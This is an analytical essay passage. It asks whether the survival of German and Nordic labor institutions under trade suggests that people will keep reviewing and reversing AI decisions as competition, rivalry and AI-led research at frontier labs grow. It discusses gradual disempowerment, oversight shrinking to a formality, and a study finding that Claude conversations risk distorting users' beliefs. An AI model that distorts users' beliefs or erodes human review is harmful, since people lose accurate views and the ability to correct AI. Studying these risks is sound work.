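Research on earlier digital technologies is mixed. In 2019, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes used the IAB's survey of German workplaces and found that those with a works council were on average less well equipped with digital technology than comparable ones without. However, councils appeared to support the technology where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because the technology made their jobs easier.

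Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found the opposite overall pattern in a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and AI tools for data analysis. The German study used a general rating of digital equipment, while the European survey covered particular technologies. The countries also give employee representatives very different powers.

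Like most research on works councils, both studies mainly report correlations. Employees may, for example, elect representatives because they expect new technology to disrupt their work.

In a 2023 study, Burdin, Belloc, Landini and Stefano Dughera compared digital monitoring in workplaces just above and just below the size at which employees gain representation rights. Workplaces with representation used more monitoring. The researchers suggest that employees object less to monitoring when their representatives can prevent its misuse. Representation would then make the technology easier for employers to adopt but less useful for disciplining staff.

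IG Metall's introduction of AI for its own 2,500 employees illustrates how such safeguards could work. Its central works council feared that time saved with AI would lead to dismissals. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* describes how the union first let employees experiment in workshops, which 230 people attended within six months, and then negotiated an agreement. The union promises not to monitor employees through their use of AI or dismiss them because AI has taken over some of their tasks. Employees may use only Microsoft's Copilot, whose data the union already had rules for. A union has political reasons to treat its own staff well, so a company under pressure to cut costs might not make the same promises.

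The evidence on AI itself is still too limited to be conclusive, but it does not suggest that works councils or unions are a major barrier to adoption. Strict dismissal rules are a more plausible barrier, at least in industries with high turnover. The agreements at IBM and DuPont left both companies free to use AI in most of their business and restricted it mainly in personnel decisions, where German councils have their strongest rights.

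### Where unions and employers disagree

In December 2026 the DGB, Germany's main union federation, and the employers' confederation BDA reached a joint position on the opportunities AI offers the economy. They could not agree on the role of codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

German unions and employers had been far apart on codetermination for months. In February, DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) called for new rules on AI, including on codetermination, so that employees would share in its benefits. In September, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026), employers asked for limits on works councils' involvement in some cases so that companies could act more freely in crises and restructuring. The proposal was not specifically about AI, but companies that reorganize around AI could well benefit from such limits.

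Unions have found it easier to agree with researchers. Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026) contains ten principles for AI at work that the service union ver.di and a research institute jointly published in November. The principles are meant to combine innovation with employees' interests, but the document is a position paper and does not bind any employer.

Klengel (2026) argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that works councils are doing their best to reduce the risks of AI, but that Germany will also need standards that apply beyond individual companies. This is also a union-side view, since Klengel directs a labor law institute at the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung. Such standards would matter most to employees without a works council, who cannot negotiate an agreement like IBM's.

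## Whether the record carries over to delegation to AI

German works councils have won limits on AI in personnel decisions while leaving companies free to use it in most other work. But a few company agreements are not enough to predict what every firm and government will do. The skeptic has to rely on the longer record of labor institutions in trading economies to argue that people will keep control of important decisions under competition.

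### The argument in four premises

The skeptic needs four claims:

1. Labor protections in the coordinated economies survived open trade in substance as well as on paper.
2. Rivalry over AI presses no harder on firms and states than trade did.
3. Codetermination is similar enough to human authority over decisions that the survival of one is evidence about the other.
4. Whatever sustained these labor institutions will still be there once AI can do most work.

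This is a reconstruction. Hall and Soskice were writing about trade in 2001, and Kulveit and colleagues do not cite them.

The skeptic can accept that companies will delegate a great deal to AI, and only has to show that competition will not push every country to the point where nobody can review or reverse what the systems do. If one of the four claims fails, people may still keep control for some other reason, but the history of labor protection would be little reason to expect that.

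### Whether partial survival is enough

Collective agreements covered about 80 percent of German employees before the 1990s and now cover 49 percent, so a critic can say that the protections survived mainly on paper. The skeptic can point to Sweden, where agreements still cover nearly nine in ten employees. Even the German figure gives the skeptic some support, because the forecast is that competition will produce maximal delegation to AI. That forecast would be wrong about Germany if half of its companies still had people who could overturn an AI system's decisions in 2050.

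The harder problem is that Kulveit and colleagues also expect human review to survive only as a formality. A country where every company employed a reviewer who approved everything would still score well in a survey of human oversight.

Germany's divide between core workers and others suggests another way human control could shrink. A bank might have a person examine every loan to a large company but let an AI system reject small borrowers with no appeal. The bank could truthfully report that people review most of the money it lends, although most of its customers would never deal with anyone who could change a decision.

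The claim that the institutions survived in substance therefore holds well for Sweden and partly for Germany. That is probably enough to support the skeptic's modest conclusion, if we count only reviewers who have the time and authority to disagree.

### A one-time cost and a growth gap

The safety rule in the earlier trade example cut what an hour's pay could buy by about 9 percent, but only once. A rich country can sustain such a loss indefinitely. Keeping people in charge of decisions could be harder to sustain if it lowers the growth rate, because the loss would then grow every year.

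Suppose two economies start at the same size. One hands decisions to AI wherever this is faster and grows by 5 percent a year. The other requires human review and grows by 2 percent. After *t* years, the slower economy is (1.02/1.05)^*t* times the size of the faster one. The table compares the slower economy with a country that takes a one-time loss of 9 percent but then grows as fast as its rival.

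| Years | One-time cost (rival = 100) | Growth gap (rival = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 100 |
| 10 | 91 | 75 |
| 20 | 91 | 56 |
| 40 | 91 | 31 |

The growth gap becomes the larger loss within four years. The slower country's output still rises by 49 percent over twenty years, and it can buy cheaper goods from its fast-growing neighbor, so it does not get poorer. Krugman's point that trading countries do not go out of business would still apply.

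The record would apply less well if the two countries were military rivals. If each spent 3 percent of its output on defense, the slower-growing country would have 56 percent of its rival's budget after twenty years, and would have to spend about 5.4 percent of its output to match it. Military competition has also done more than trade to make states alike, at least in the institutions that supply armies.

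Nobody has yet measured a growth gap like this between countries. AI saves American workers more time than European workers, but the difference is about one percent of working hours, which is closer to a one-time loss for Europe than to slower growth. The best evidence that a lead could compound comes from the companies that build AI, because they can use each model to help develop the next.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers thought that much of the speedup came from the help of AI.

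However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a small example of rivalry making it harder for outsiders to check what a company does. The estimate also concerns the speed of one company's research, and faster research may have little effect on a whole economy if factories, hospitals and power grids take years to change.

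### Catching up later or buying in

The skeptic can reply that a cautious country need not stay behind forever. It could let others make the expensive mistakes and adopt AI once it is cheaper and safer, much as Japan copied European institutions in the nineteenth century. If the slower economy changes course after twenty years and grows by 8 percent a year while its rival continues at 5 percent, it would catch up after about 21 more years. If it only matched the rival's 5 percent, it would remain at 56 percent of the rival's size.

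But a country can catch up without keeping its institutions. If it catches up by removing human review, it has still converged on its rival's arrangement, only later. Delay helps the skeptic's case only if people meanwhile find ways to supervise fast systems cheaply, so that the latecomer can adopt AI and keep control of it.

The cautious country could avoid this problem by buying shares in companies abroad and using the returns to support a slower economy at home. Suppose it starts with a fund equal to one year's output, earns 5 percent a year and reinvests everything for twenty years. The fund would then yield about 9 percent of the country's output each year, raising its income from 56 to 61 percent of its rival's output. A fund three times as large would raise it to 71 percent. Foreign shares can therefore reduce the loss, but a country would need an enormous fund to eliminate it, and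 its rival's government could tax or seize the assets.

AI might also make everyone so rich that falling behind matters less. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) accept that abundance could soften competitive pressure but doubt that the pressure would end. They note that geopolitical tensions have risen sharply in recent years even though the world has never been wealthier.

The claim that AI puts no more pressure on national institutions than trade does is doubtful but not refuted. Its truth depends mainly on whether human review lowers a country's output once or slows its growth for decades.

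### Whether codetermination resembles human control

Codetermination divides authority among people. When a manager has to negotiate with a works council, both sides still expect a person to make the decision. The record is evidence that owners can tolerate sharing some authority with employees, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would keep making decisions themselves when a machine could do it more cheaply.

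Employee representatives also seldom stop a technology, since works councils have little say over business decisions and shareholders can outvote most worker directors.

German works councils already have a legal right to consent on certain matters, which courts and conciliation committees enforce. The German parliament could extend this right to the removal of a human's power to overturn decisions about employees. Employers, unions and judges would already know the procedure, whereas a country without such rights would first have to give someone the standing to object. The right would apply only in workplaces that have a council, and it would not protect customers or citizens.

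Review also takes more ongoing work than consent. A works council negotiates over a system once, or each time it changes, whereas a person who reviews decisions has to keep reviewing them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

The pressure to drop review grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose a software project takes 80 hours to write and 20 hours to review. Dropping the review would save a fifth of the time, and most managers would probably think the review worth keeping. Then AI cuts the writing to 2 hours. The review still takes 20 hours, so dropping it would now save 91 percent of the time, and a rival that skips it can finish eleven projects in the time a careful company needs for one.

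Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Codetermination has not been tested by rising costs of this kind, since its cost to companies has stayed so small that researchers have trouble detecting it.

A company could save time by reviewing only a sample of the code. If its staff checked a tenth of it, the project would take 4 hours. People would still have control as long as they could find and reverse serious mistakes in time, which is easier for a billing program than for a missile. Mistakes also cost money, so a rival that skips review will not always win.

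Finally, a right of consent protects only what its holders want to protect. German works councils have often accepted longer hours in return for job security. A council might similarly let an AI system run the rota, with no appeal, in exchange for a promise of no dismissals, and its members might think this a good bargain.

Some people may give up control without any competitive pressure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for the risk of leaving users with false beliefs, or leading them to judge or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a high risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in separate data on user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and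 colleagues suggest this could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

Their study covers private users, many of whom asked about relationships or health, and it mostly measures the potential for harm. It cannot show how a works council or a board of directors would behave, but it does suggest that a legal right to refuse may go unused because people like what the system offers.

The comparison with codetermination is therefore loose. It supports the idea that companies can remain profitable when other people have to agree to their plans, and it offers a model for new laws. But it is poor evidence that managers will keep authority they would rather delegate.

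### When employers no longer need workers

Strong labor institutions have depended partly on employers' need for workers. A strike is less of a threat if AI systems can keep production going without the strikers. Suppose a factory loses €100,000 a day when everyone stops work. If AI systems can maintain four-fifths of production, the same strike costs the owners €20,000 a day, while the strikers lose as much pay as before.

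Workers' leverage need not decline in step with automation. If all production passes through one stage that still needs people, a strike there costs the full €100,000 no matter how much of the other work AI does. The staff who review code at Anthropic may be in this position now. Their leverage gives the company another reason to automate their work, but until it does so, they could be harder to replace than ever. Sharma and colleagues likewise expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they face fully autonomous systems.

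Hall and Soskice identified a second reason for employers to support job security, which is that it encourages workers to learn specialized skills. This reason could disappear before AI does the skilled work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop paying for skills that they expect machines to make worthless. A machine-tool maker that expects to need no machinists in ten years has little reason to train apprentices today, or to defend the works council that made the training attractive. Employers could thus leave the coalition that supports coordinated institutions because of a forecast, even if it later proves wrong.

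Drago and Laine extend the argument from employers to governments. They argue that powerful organizations invest in ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organizations' hold on power. Labor-replacing AI would weaken both reasons, a result they call the intelligence curse. To illustrate how technology can change the balance of power, they cite the ancient shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have the best weapons. Iron could equip whole armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth then became less concentrated.

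The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people. But outcomes differ widely among resource-rich countries. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had autocratic rulers and resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that some oil-rich rulers build welfare states because they face threats of revolt.

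Norway is more encouraging for the skeptic, because it is also one of the small corporatist states that Katzenstein studied. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, close to the share that mining supplies in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Yet Congo is one of the world's five poorest countries, while Norway has a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest administration when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

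This supports the reply that votes, law and ownership can sustain institutions even when a government depends less on its citizens' work. German labor law gives some further support. As unions weakened, legally required equal representation for workers on boards declined much less than industry agreements, which depend on union strength. Parliament also introduced a minimum wage for workers whom unions could no longer protect.

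Drago and Laine do not think institutions alone will be stable. Oil replaces a source of revenue, but the state still needs people to staff its ministries, police and army. AI could replace those people too, and unlike oil it will not run out. Norway gets most of its public revenue from sources other than oil, so its record does not show what happens when a state hardly needs its people. Drago and Laine therefore want to spread technologies that keep ordinary people economically useful. They also suggest watching the sources of public revenue for a warning. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, and a much larger share would mean that governments depended less on people's earnings.

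Each support the skeptic names also has a weakness. Voters can lose influence if they rely on the state for their income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that distributes the wealth AI produces gains leverage over its citizens, who no longer finance it through their taxes. Laws last only while someone defends them, and Finland's government recently showed how quickly a majority can change labor law against union opposition. Owning wealth may not preserve power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy owned most of the wealth before the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

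The claim that the old supports will last looks reasonable while AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. It becomes the weakest part of the skeptic's argument if AI can do nearly everything, because no country has faced such conditions. For the same reason, history cannot show that these institutions would fail.

### Surviving with less influence

A country can keep its institutions and still lose much of its influence over how the world develops. Kulveit and colleagues raise this possibility in discussing limits on AI. If only some countries adopt such limits, the most powerful economies may be in states where people have the least control.

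Suppose the world consists of ten economies of equal size. Nine keep human review and grow by 2 percent a year, while one delegates everything it can and grows by 5 percent. That country produces 17 percent of world output after twenty years and 26 percent after forty. It takes about 76 years to produce more than the other nine combined. If it grows by 20 percent a year instead, this takes about 14 years. The convergence thesis fails for nine countries out of ten in both cases, because none of them has changed its institutions. But in the fast case, most of the world economy soon runs without human review.

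Output may also be a poor measure of influence if a few companies make the choices that matter most. A works council in Stuttgart can negotiate over how its employer uses an AI model, but it has no say in how a company in San Francisco builds the next one.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much AI development AI does itself. By its figures, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Campbell (2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Some caution is fair, since people still supervised the work and could reverse it.

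The speed of the change matters more than its level. Six months is less time than many works councils need to negotiate one agreement. Anthropic adds that it expects the figures would shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. It does not say in which direction, but the remark suggests that how much it delegates depends partly on what its rivals do.

Anthropic's conduct fits this reading. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that the company had sped up. Competition is one explanation. Another is that the company was preparing to go public and stood to profit from better models whatever its rivals did.

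A small number of leading companies could therefore settle much of the question before most employers have decided anything. But Drago and Laine expect AI to advance gradually enough that no single company or country gains an overwhelming lead, and customers, including those in countries with strong labor rights, can refuse systems they cannot supervise. Still, even if a skeptic shows that Sweden will keep human review, Sweden's choice may not matter much elsewhere.

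### Pressure that governments fear

Governments may hold back from regulating AI because of losses they have suffered or losses they expect. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that the White House was wary of any measure that might cause American companies to lose ground to Asian rivals. This was fear of a future loss, since American and Chinese companies led the field at the time.

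Britain's motives are less clear. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

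The government nevertheless has no timetable for its own AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles to come before further national legislation. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a comprehensive AI law.

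The delay has possible explanations other than a fear of regulating alone, which Business Quarter does not report as a motive. The government's reply to the committee stressed the role of existing regulators. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. An international agreement might also work better than a British law, which has limited force over companies that develop their models in America or China.

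Britain's response would be more revealing if the G20 failed to agree. A government that mainly wanted wider reach could still pass a national law as second best, while one that feared losing business to less regulated countries would be more likely to keep waiting. In either case, people in Britain would have no new legal protection in the meantime. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

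Other countries have moved sooner, at least in words. In September Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that more than twenty countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reports that Britain had not signed the declaration by September 22. This pattern only partly matches the old divide between coordinated and liberal economies. Two Nordic countries led and Britain held back, but Canada and Ireland, which joined, are also liberal economies. Signing a declaration also requires very little of a country.

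The companies have begun to discuss shared limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each laboratory commit not to pass certain levels of capability until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing comparable data and offering to collaborate on shared measures. The main measure Pachocki had proposed was how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objected that this measure is unaffected by the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect the limit while making its models much more capable.

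Common limits of this kind are more like a German industry agreement than like codetermination. Industry agreements keep employers from undercutting one another on pay, and a shared limit could keep AI companies from undercutting one another on spending for human review. But an agreement among AI companies could weaken, as the German ones have, if a capable developer left or stayed outside. It would also begin without the unions and courts that helped hold German employers to their agreements.
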